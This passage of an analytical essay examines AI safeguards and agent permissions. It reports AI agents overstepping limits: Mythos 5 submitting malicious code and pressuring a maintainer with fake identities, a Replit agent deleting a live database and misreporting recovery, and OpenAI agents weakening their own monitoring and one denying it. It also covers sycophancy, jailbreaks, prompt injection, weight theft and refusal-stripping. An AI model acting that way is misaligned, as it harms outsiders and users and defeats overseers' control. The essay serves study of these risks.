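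OpenAI's approach gives the public model a second layer of protection, since GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses these requests if its filters fail. It also creates a second set of weights that OpenAI has to guard, and anyone who stole the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber would have a model that already refuses very little. Because fine-tuning removes refusals so easily, stealing those weights instead of the public model's would probably not save a capable thief much work.

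Fewer safeguards also mean less protection against the model's own mistakes. OpenAI names misalignment as a risk alongside misuse. In a UK government test in July, Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards off submitted malicious code to a real software project. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained its newest model of this kind, released in November, to stay within the scope that researchers set. Access remains restricted to authorised security researchers (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*).

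### Quick to switch, slow to approve

A provider can change a customer's safeguards with little more than an edit to the account's settings. On Anthropic's smaller plans, the permissive configuration turns on automatically as soon as the company approves an application. Nearly all the delay comes from deciding whom to approve.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. The lowest, for defensive work, is open to individuals, who must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The second, for authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems, is open only to organisations and allows up to 75 users. A testing firm needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation, or a business registration at least a year old plus certified staff and proof of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but reviews have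 been taking longer. The third tier covers tests of power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks, and allows 25 users. The US government takes part in each review, and there is no target time.

After approval, an administrator at a large customer still has to assign the access to particular staff, and customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. Under the terms, a security firm needs separate permission to use its access for clients.

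Someone who wants to misuse a model has three main ways to get past these checks: pass as a legitimate applicant, recruit someone who already has access, or steal a login. Anthropic's technical rules mostly address stolen logins. Customers must replace the keys their programs use at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. OpenAI has required individual members of its programme to use hardware security keys since September.

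The cap on users limits how many people an attacker could bribe or deceive. If an organisation exceeds its cap, all its workspaces lose the access until it is back within the limit. Other requirements are weaker because organisations only attest that they run background checks and control their staff's devices, and a dishonest applicant could lie. But lying to a provider under a real or borrowed identity leaves a trail, which downloading an altered copy at home generally doesn't.

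### Ways past the provider

These safeguards work only while the provider keeps sole control of the weights. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, which has the same weights. The classifiers, identity checks and logs would stay on Anthropic's computers. The copied model would still have its trained refusals, but those are easy to remove. Theft would therefore turn a hosted model into something like an open-weight one, at first only for the thief, then for everyone if the thief published the weights.

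People can copy a model's capabilities without stealing its files by training another model on its answers. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to distil its models this way, often through thousands of fake accounts. The resulting model is usually an imperfect copy, but the people who train it decide what safeguards it has. This is why Fable 5's classifiers screen for distillation as well as weapons and hacking.

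Somebody on the provider's staff who can lift a filter could do it for money, out of conviction or under threat, without having to take anything, and the customer who benefits would look like any other approved user. Requiring a second person to approve each change makes this harder, as does keeping a log that the insider can't edit. Customers can face similar pressure. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers the risk that an applicant could divert its access or be forced to share it. It also says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

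A provider can also change a default in ways that its customers would reject. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a rule that made it give worse answers to questions about building advanced AI, without telling users when this happened. Customers learned of the rule only because Anthropic had disclosed it in a long technical document, and developers were furious. Anthropic quickly changed the rule, and such questions now get a visible refusal or an answer from a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!* objects even to the revised rule, because it restricts people who might build competing products.

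Finally, some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models. Screening can miss training examples that look harmless individually but can still weaken a model's refusals.

### The suspension of June 2026

Central control also lets a provider make a model safer, or unavailable, for everyone at once. On 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order included foreign nationals in the United States, among them Anthropic employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

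The order did not restrict American users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the model. The Miami Herald reports that Anthropic's website showed the model as unavailable within hours. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud service, which also sold access, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to the British broadcaster LBC. Anthropic's other models remained available.

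The shutdown was fast and complete, but it took Mythos 5 away from everyone, including the defenders Anthropic had vetted. A provider can cut off some users and not others only if it can tell them apart, and Anthropic knew far more about its vetted customers than about the general public.

Restoring the models took much longer. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. In the meantime, Anthropic built the new classifier and the government tested it. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

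Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the order was justified. Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The letter to the company contained no details of the security concern, and the government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed its legal basis. A fast switch is valuable when nobody yet knows how bad a failure is, because waiting for proof could be worse. But if the evidence stays secret, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible precaution from a mistake.

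### Three mistakes and how long they lasted

Nobody ordered OpenAI and xAI to reverse the changes that caused the GPT-4o and Grok errors of 2025, so the companies first had to notice that something was wrong.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too much, even when they described harmful plans. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had thought the model was slightly off, but that automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. By Sunday the company had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's instructions, which reduced the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The bad default lasted around four days, and about half of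 that time passed before OpenAI acted.

Companies can undo a change to instructions quickly. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the instructions for Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Users noticed the same day, and the replies stopped within about a day. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's review process. The insider's change was easy to detect only because Grok's replies were public. If someone had quietly lifted a filter for one customer, the change might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

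xAI promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. Late on 7 July, however, the company made an update that put old instructions back into use, including one that encouraged Grok to offend people. Grok went on to post antisemitic remarks and praise Hitler. xAI switched off its replies on X the following afternoon, about 16 hours after the update, and said that the underlying model had not been at fault. It could remove the instructions and delete the posts, but by then other people had already copied and shared them.

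## Operating modes and permissions in AI agents

Grok's faulty instructions led it to write offensive posts. A bad setting in an agent can also lead it to delete files, make a mistaken payment or publish a company's private code. The people who set up an agent therefore have to decide what it may do without asking, as well as what it may say.

### What an agent's configuration includes

A small shop might use an agent to maintain its website. The model proposes each step, and the instructions describe the job and what to leave alone. Tools turn the model's text into actions, such as editing a page or running a command. The tools' credentials, such as passwords and keys, determine which accounts and databases they can reach. Network settings determine whether a command can contact the whole internet, a few approved addresses or nothing. The permission mode determines which steps need a person's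 approval.

An agent's model, instructions and access can each change while the others stay the same, so the model's name is not enough to judge how safe the agent is. A model that works on a copy of a website with no internet connection can do little damage, but the same model with the owner's bank login could empty the account. Testing the model in conversation covers only the model and its instructions, not what the agent can access.

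### The modes of a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows the usual range of modes. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six:

| Mode | What usually runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Reading files and exploring the project | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Manual | Reading files in the project and running commands that only read | The user approves or refuses each one |
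| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder | The user approves or refuses each one |
| Auto | Reading, and most edits inside the project folder | A second model reviews most of them and blocks some |
| Don't ask | What Manual mode allows, plus actions the user approved in advance | The program refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few, such as deleting the home folder, still need approval |

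"Don't ask" is the closest of the six modes to the fail-safe rule of 1975, despite its reckless-sounding name, because the program refuses any action that is not on the list of allowed actions. It suits automated jobs, where nobody is present to answer permission requests.

In a terminal, a user can cycle through auto, manual, accept edits and plan by pressing two keys. Bypass mode has to be enabled when starting the session. The first time, the user must also accept a warning that they are responsible for what the agent does, which later sessions skip. Anthropic advises using this mode only in an isolated environment, where the agent can't damage the user's own machine. Another setting, whose name includes "even more dangerously", removes the prompt that normally appears before the agent deletes critical folders.

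An employer can block auto and bypass modes through centrally managed settings. Settings files inside a project can't turn on either mode, so a project downloaded from a stranger can't loosen the restraints on the agent that opens it. Claude Code also treats its own settings as protected files, so general permission to edit files doesn't cover them. This partly answers Saltzer and Schroeder's question about who can change the access rules. In bypass mode, however, the agent can edit protected files too.

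### Why people leave the mode that asks

Someone who has approved forty harmless edits is unlikely to read the next one carefully, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most proposed steps are harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so this figure doesn't prove carelessness. But every prompt interrupts the user and seldom benefits them. As a hypothetical example, if one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and a programmer answers 100 a day, a dangerous prompt will appear about once every 100 working days and look much like the others.

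People switch to automatic approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have partly replaced approving each step with watching the work and intervening when needed. This is a reasonable way to supervise an agent that edits text, but a person can't react in time to stop a deletion that takes a tenth of a second.

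Claude Code makes it easy to leave Manual mode. When it asks for permission to run a command, one of the answers approves the command and also switches the session to auto mode. The user sees this option just as the request interrupts their work, when switching is most tempting.

Auto mode is Anthropic's compromise between constant permission prompts and none. A classifier reviews proposed actions before they run. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage and running code straight from the internet, but it lets the agent install software the project already lists. If the review produces no verdict, the action doesn't run. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the program goes back to asking the user. When Claude Code itself sends an action to the classifier, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because someone might have planted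 text there to manipulate the review.

When auto mode came out, developers had to enable it before they could select it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Ordinary terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or employer has chosen another mode. For many programmers, a model, rather than a person, now approves the agent's actions by default. This is safer than the bypass mode that many of them might otherwise have picked, but probably less safe than having a person read every prompt. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". In an early test, its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

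### Stated settings and enforced limits

An instruction such as "never touch the customer records" is text that the model reads, and it makes some actions less likely. A limit outside the model applies to whatever the model proposes. In Claude Code, the program around the model enforces the permission rules. Anthropic explains that instructions can shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows.

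If a user in auto mode tells the agent "don't push", meaning not to send its changes to the shared copy of the code, the classifier will block attempts to do so. But the classifier finds this instruction by rereading the conversation each time. During a long task, the conversation may get too long for the model, and the program then replaces the older part with a summary (a step called compaction), which may omit the instruction. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the program stores separately and applies in every mode, including bypass.

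Deny rules can miss a command because they match it as written, and there is often another way to write it. An isolated environment, or sandbox, is more reliable because the operating system limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, however it is written. By default, however, Claude Code can retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and in bypass mode the retry needs no approval. A stricter setting turns the retry off.

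People sometimes believe a limit is enforced when it is only stated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The false statement may well have made things worse, since a model has less reason to hold back if it takes every target to be simulated. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work for similar cases and found no others as serious.

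### One deletion under three restraints

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear some old test records, and the agent wrongly decides to delete the whole database, which also holds real customers' records.

If the only restraint on an AI agent is an instruction not to delete the database, the outcome depends on how the model weighs that instruction against everything else it has read. The model will usually comply, but if it doesn't, nothing else will prevent the deletion.

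A permission prompt stops the program and shows the developer the command before it runs. A developer who reads a harmful command will refuse it, but one who has approved similar commands all afternoon, or who can't tell which database the command affects, may approve it. No prompt appears if the developer has switched to a mode that runs commands without approval.

In the third set-up, the agent connects to the database with a credential that lets it read records but not change or delete them. The database server rejects a delete command even if the model fails to follow its instructions and the developer approves it.

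The chance of losing the data is roughly

P(loss) = p × a × c,

where p is the chance that the agent attempts the deletion, a is the chance that the attempt gets past the prompt, and c is the chance that the credential permits it. With invented values of p = 0.001, a = 0.9 and c = 1, the loss occurs in 9 of 10,000 tasks. More careful reading might bring a down to 0.1 and the losses to one in 10,000. Setting c to zero prevents them all, and nobody has to stay alert.

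A credential that forbids deletion but permits changes does not reduce c to zero, because an agent could still overwrite every record with blanks. An agent might also find an administrator's password in another file. The read-only credential prevents the agent from doing the job the developer wanted done. The usual solution is to give the agent full control over a copy of the database and no access to the original.

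In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the agent, had declared a freeze on changes. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had credentials that allowed it to delete data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced an automatic separation of development databases from live ones. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. The separation is more important, because it also protects users who forget to select the planning mode.

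An agent can also read permission into an instruction that doesn't grant it. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's internal safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one of the agents later denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be benign persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were working on internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't count the cases among its most severe.

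Claude Code's auto mode requires a user who wants to lift a block to name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" does not lift the block on force-pushing, which overwrites the history of shared code, unless the user also names the branch. The rule still relies on a model to interpret what the user wrote. A monitoring system that the agent has no credentials to change would not depend on anyone's interpretation.

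### The UK test of Mythos 5

A test by the UK's AISI in July 2026 shows how much of an agent's behavior comes from its configuration and how much from the model's disposition. AISI asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network. It gave them open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. The models are not available to the public in this configuration.

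AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies to vetted defenders, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its first alert and found no resulting harm.

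AISI had opened the connection itself, so the agent had not broken out of anything. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task description made it look as though no permitted solution existed. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because Mythos 5 sometimes behaved this way even when it had the information to solve the task as intended.

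Later experiments compared models under the same settings. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated security tasks with cybersecurity filters off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The settings made the attacks possible, but their frequency depended heavily on the model.

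A low attack rate doesn't always mean a safer disposition. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly stated that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so its rate might rise above zero if attacking were easier. The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that they were being tested, which may be why they held back. GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate is hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

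The same researchers tested how well a written boundary would have worked. They edited the summary that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue in a simulation. With 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, the model continued the attack in every run they observed. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

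An explicit ban therefore cut the rate from 100% to 12%, a large effect for one section of text but still far too weak to rely on where a single attack could do serious damage. The ban might have worked better in the user's own instructions than in a summary, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. But the model still has to interpret any written boundary meant to restrain it. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI assistant, though a human programmer who uses an AI assistant is just as likely to have such a file. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported carrying on.

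As its main remedy, AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. In its later summary, AISI (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### Instructions that steer both ways

A short instruction can change a model's behaviour a great deal in either direction. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured this for power-seeking. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid shutdown, gain resources and escape monitoring, because these help with almost any goal.

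The study used 76 written scenarios and six versions of the open-weight model Qwen3. Hoscilowicz added one of two short endings to each scenario. One told the model to prioritise finishing its task and preserve its ability to act. The other told it to be transparent, accept being overridden, and never deceive or resist shutdown. Another model then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed power-seeking behaviour.

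| Qwen3 version | Power-seeking answers, first ending | Power-seeking answers, second ending |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4 billion, assistant | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30 billion, base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30 billion, assistant | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30 billion, reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The endings shifted the larger assistant model by 79 percentage points and its base version by only 35. Training a model to follow instructions made it much easier to restrain, but also easier to make less restrained. With the first ending, the larger assistant refused on safety grounds only about 13% of the time.

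Smaller differences in the table mean little. The percentages for the assistant and reasoning versions are based on 71 scored answers each, so the difference between 4.2% and 2.8% is one answer. Every run in the study had an added ending, so the results do not show how these models behave by default. The study also measures what a model writes about an imagined situation. Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about an attack that it then carried out, so a sentence that works this well in an imagined situation may work less well forty steps into a difficult task.

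Hoscilowicz argues that the results show a dilemma between safety and security. Safety requires that a system's owner can steer it reliably, for instance by telling it to stop, while security requires that nobody else can steer it towards harm. If the owner and other people can steer it by the same means, improving either safety or security tends to weaken the other. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can steer it as its owner does. One proposal is to distribute models in an encrypted form that people can run but not modify, but this is still far too slow for large models. The only widely used solution is to keep the weights private.

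Agents have the problem even when the weights are private, because they read text from strangers. A web page or an email can contain instructions meant for the agent, which is called prompt injection. Mythos 5 tried this on other people's coding assistants during AISI's test. The owner's instructions and the stranger's both reach the model as text, and the model can confuse them. A credential or a sandbox avoids this part of the dilemma because the owner can change it from outside, and text on a web page can't alter it unless the agent has the power to change its own limits.

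## Whom a removable safeguard deters

A removable safeguard stops only people who would rather give up than remove it, whereas a read-only credential stops experts and beginners alike. The value of a removable safeguard therefore depends on how many people it stops and how much harm they would have done. Researchers have built two models that treat the effort of removal as a deterrent, but both require a figure that nobody has measured.

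### Friction as a price

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer of a hosted model could work out whether its safeguards deter enough people. The paper considers a misuser who is a novice in the field, has less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

The developer first measures the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need answered, and hired testers try to get useful answers to them. For each tester, the developer plots the hours spent against the number of requests fulfilled. If a tester does something that would get a real user banned, the developer leaves the account open but adds the time a real user would need to get a new one.

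The developer also needs two estimates from experts. One is the distribution of willingness, meaning how long different people will keep trying before they give up. The other is the chance that someone succeeds after a given number of hours with an unrestricted model. The expected harm per year is then

R = n × H × ∫ p(t) w(t) dt,

where n is the number of attempts per year, H is the harm done by a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t hours, and w(t) describes how many people are willing to spend t hours. Safeguards delay success. If someone could get a certain set of answers in 10 hours without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards takes another 30, the chance of success that used to arrive at 10 hours now arrives at 40. The developer calculates R with the safeguards in place and subtracts the R of a world without the model. The difference is the risk that the product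 adds.

As an illustration, suppose that willingness follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 hours. The share of people still trying after t hours is e^(−t/40), so 78% would last 10 hours but only 37% would last 40. The safeguards in the example would cut the number who get that far by 53%. With this distribution, someone who has already spent 10 hours is as likely to carry on for another 30 as someone who has just begun. The share that c hours of friction deters is therefore always

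1 − e^(−c/40),

however long the rest of the plan takes. Ten minutes of friction deters about 0.4% of people, and 40 hours deters about 63%.

The Financial Times and Alice needed about ten minutes to strip the safeguards from Llama 3.3, so this illustration makes the refusals of a published model look almost worthless. But the result depends heavily on how persistence is distributed among would-be misusers. The overall mean would still be about 40 hours if 90% of them gave up after 15 minutes on average and the other 10% persisted for about 400 hours on average.

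| Friction | Deterred, if everyone belongs to one group | Deterred, if most are casual and a few are persistent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.4% | 44% |
| 8 hours | 18% | 90% |
| 40 hours | 63% | 91% |
| 120 hours | 95% | 93% |

The figures in both columns are invented. They illustrate that the effect of a small barrier depends almost entirely on how many misusers are barely trying, so the average willingness of misusers is a poor guide to it. The figures also count people rather than harm. Someone who gives up after ten minutes would probably have done little damage, while a ten-minute obstacle will hardly slow the novice whom Clymer and colleagues describe, who is ready to spend weeks. A safeguard that is quick to remove may therefore prevent a lot of petty misuse but do almost nothing to stop the rare person planning a catastrophe.

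Clymer and colleagues did not design their method for open-weight models. Their example combines refusal training with filters, identity checks, bans, rewards for reported jailbreaks and daily fixes, so a misuser has to keep spending time as they make more requests. With published weights, a misuser has to remove the refusals only once, and later harmful requests take no more effort than the first.

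Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, though they argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, so the model leaves out people who would have started a project if the first refusal hadn't put them off. Another is that only time counts, so fear of getting caught has no effect unless it makes a project take longer. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than having no model.

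### When a removable safeguard is worth having

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, weighs deterrence against the cost to everyone else. Part of that study compares two ways of publishing the same weights, with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. It assumes that sophisticated misusers can remove the safeguards and gain equally from either release, while the safeguards put off some opportunistic misusers. The advantage of including the safeguards is

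(d × m − B × f × D + Δb) / r + ΔI.

The terms are as follows:

- d is the share of opportunistic misuse that the safeguards deter.
- m is the yearly harm from opportunistic misuse if nothing deters it.
- f is the share of their benefit from the model that defenders lose because the safeguards get in the way.
- D is the protective capability that defenders would get from the unrestricted model.
- B is the yearly harm that one unit of this capability prevents.
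- Δb is the change in other yearly benefits, such as freedom to customise the model. It is negative if the safeguards reduce them.
- r is the discount rate. Dividing by it adds up all future years and gives later ones less weight.
- ΔI is the difference in one-time, irreversible loss between releasing the model without safeguards and releasing it with them.

Commey assumes that sophisticated misusers do the same harm under both releases. That harm therefore cancels out, however large it is, and has no term of its own.

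Commey's illustrative values are d = 0.62, m = 0.62, f = 0.13, r = 0.35 and ΔI = 0.14. D is 1.50, of which 0.95 comes from using the model directly and 0.55 from many independent defenders taking part. The other benefits fall from 0.40 to 0.34, so Δb is −0.06. With B set to 1, the advantage is

(0.384 − 0.195 − 0.06) / 0.35 + 0.14 ≈ 0.51.

The units are arbitrary, so only the sign of the result and the comparisons are meaningful. The result is positive, and Commey concludes that a safeguard can be worth including even though the people most able to do harm can remove it. With these values, the safeguard breaks even when it deters about 33% of opportunistic misuse.

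Some of the inputs are easy to question. It isn't obvious why a release with safeguards should cause less irreversible loss, since nobody can recall either set of weights and anyone can remove the safeguards. If ΔI, the difference in irreversible loss, is zero, the break-even point rises to 41%. Doubling B, the value of defensive work, has a larger effect. It raises the break-even point to 65%, just above the 62% that Commey assumes, so the safeguards are no longer worth having. In Commey's full model, by contrast, extra defensive capability prevents less harm once defenders are ahead, and the advantage of the safeguards grows to about 0.84.

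Commey also compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. The other two policies, keeping the model hosted and giving selected defenders early access, came first in the rest. Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The range for deterrence ran from 30% to 85%, so the comparison barely covered cases where a safeguard deters almost nobody.

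The ten-minute removal raises that case. If the time misusers are willing to spend follows the single exponential distribution, a barrier would have to take about 16 hours to deter the necessary 33%. Ten minutes deters 0.4%, and the advantage of 0.51 becomes a loss of about 0.58. In the population of mostly casual misusers, ten minutes deters 44%, and the safeguards are worth having. This assumes that all misusers are equally harmful, which probably overstates the safeguards' value. Both calculations use the same formula and barrier, so the disagreement is about who the misusers are.

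### What ready-made copies do to deterrence

Someone who can download one of the thousands of altered copies has no reason to spend even ten minutes removing the safeguards. Commey's formula can be used to estimate how much this matters. Suppose that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse when no altered copies exist, and that a share s of the people they would have deterred use a copy instead. Deterrence then falls to 0.62 × (1 − s), which reaches the break-even point when s is about 46%. The drawbacks of the original safeguards therefore outweigh their benefits if more than about 46% of the people whom refusals would have deterred know about altered copies and can run them.

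Defenders can download the same copies, however, which reduces the friction f as well as the deterrence d. If both fell to zero, the advantage would be about −0.03. Including the safeguards would then make little difference, because hardly anyone would be using the safeguarded version for work where they mattered. It would be worse if the deterrence disappeared and the friction remained. This seems fairly likely, because a petty criminal is less careful about software than a bank's security team, which may have rules against running a stranger's altered model. Malspark's discovery of malware in such files is a good reason for those rules.

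Sellers lower deterrence further by turning altered models into finished products. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports a search of 16,106 listings on three underground forums, which found 32 that referred to altered models and named 61 such models in total. Most of the 32 promoted applications built on altered models. Buyers can use these applications without knowing what a model's weights are or how to change them. The listings are few, but one skilled seller can serve many customers. Commey's division of misusers into sophisticated and opportunistic does not include people who sell the skill of the first group to the second.

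### What misusers actually use

The best evidence on real offenders comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, in which Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied posts from cybercrime forums. They identified 97,895 AI-related discussions between November 2022 and December 2025, closely analysed about 3,200 of them, and later added a smaller sample that runs to July 2026.

Most of the forum members who used AI used ordinary commercial products. Sellers had promoted "dark AI" services, supposedly built for crime, but buyers rarely described any success with them. When the operators of one widely reported service closed it, they said it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak. Beginners complained that they couldn't get working code out of AI tools, and usually did better with scripts other people had written. Experienced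 programmers found the tools useful, mostly for routine work that no model would refuse.

This supports the assumption that safeguards do not deter sophisticated misusers, but for a different reason than Commey gives. Many skilled offenders don't need to remove safeguards, because what they want from a model looks like ordinary programming. It also suggests that lack of skill does more than refusals to prevent beginners from committing complex crimes.

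Trials in biology give a mixed picture of how much skill matters. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous work. The participants were study volunteers, not criminals, and they worked on written problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a physical laboratory, where people who used the models lost confidence in the models' helpfulness between the second week and the eighth. Heavier use did not predict success on one of the main tasks. The researchers suggest that participants may have needed more prompting skill than a four-hour training session gave them.

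Safeguards did hinder people on the forums. Hughes and colleagues report that from late 2024 members found it increasingly hard to get jailbreaks for the main commercial models, and that the ones they found usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak keeps working because the model doesn't change. They complained that these models were slower, less useful and needed expensive hardware.

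The forum evidence supports safeguards on hosted models more than it supports removable ones. People avoided open-weight models mostly because of the models' quality and the hardware needed to run them, and the quality gap is closing. Commey cites a July 2026 AISI estimate that the leading open-weight models match the cyber abilities of hosted models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

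One sign in the forum data that refusals deter unskilled people is that a seller in 2023 charged $1 per fake nude image of a woman, or $75 for 90. Customers would have had little reason to pay if they could easily make the images themselves. Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers could track such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. A falling price would mean the barrier was getting weaker.

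The forums are open to anyone, so they provide little evidence about organised gangs or people who work alone and keep quiet. Someone who has found a profitable use for an altered model has good reason not to post about it. Hughes and colleagues reply that earlier innovations in cybercrime soon produced guides and tools for sale, and that they would expect to see some for altered models too. That argument is reasonable for common crimes, but it provides little evidence about rare and serious ones.

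Outside AI, researchers have directly measured the effect of a very small barrier. Google changed the warning it shows when someone searches for child sexual abuse material, and added encouragement to seek help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) compares sessions before and after the change with sessions in five other countries. The share of people who searched for such material again was 3.8 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

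A person can scroll past a warning in seconds. In the illustration with a single exponential distribution, ten seconds of friction would deter 0.007% of people. The warning's measured effect was hundreds of times larger, so some people evidently give up very easily, as in the population of mostly casual misusers. But the warning may have worked by making searchers feel watched or ashamed, and a model running on someone's own computer has less of that effect. The study also could not track people who looked elsewhere.

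Other evidence suggests that many do look elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, a website for fake pornography, closed in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) acknowledges that such measures can cause acute disruption, but finds overall that the activity survives them.

None of these studies measures d. A direct test would give one group of likely misusers a safeguarded open-weight model and another group an unrestricted version, which no ethics committee would approve. Researchers could come closer by comparing misuse before and after someone publishes the first unrestricted copy of a popular model.

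### What safeguards cost defenders

The friction term f is easier to measure. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which teams of US students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused, deflected or gave uselessly general answers to 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off the ways into a computer) and 34.3% for analysing malicious software.

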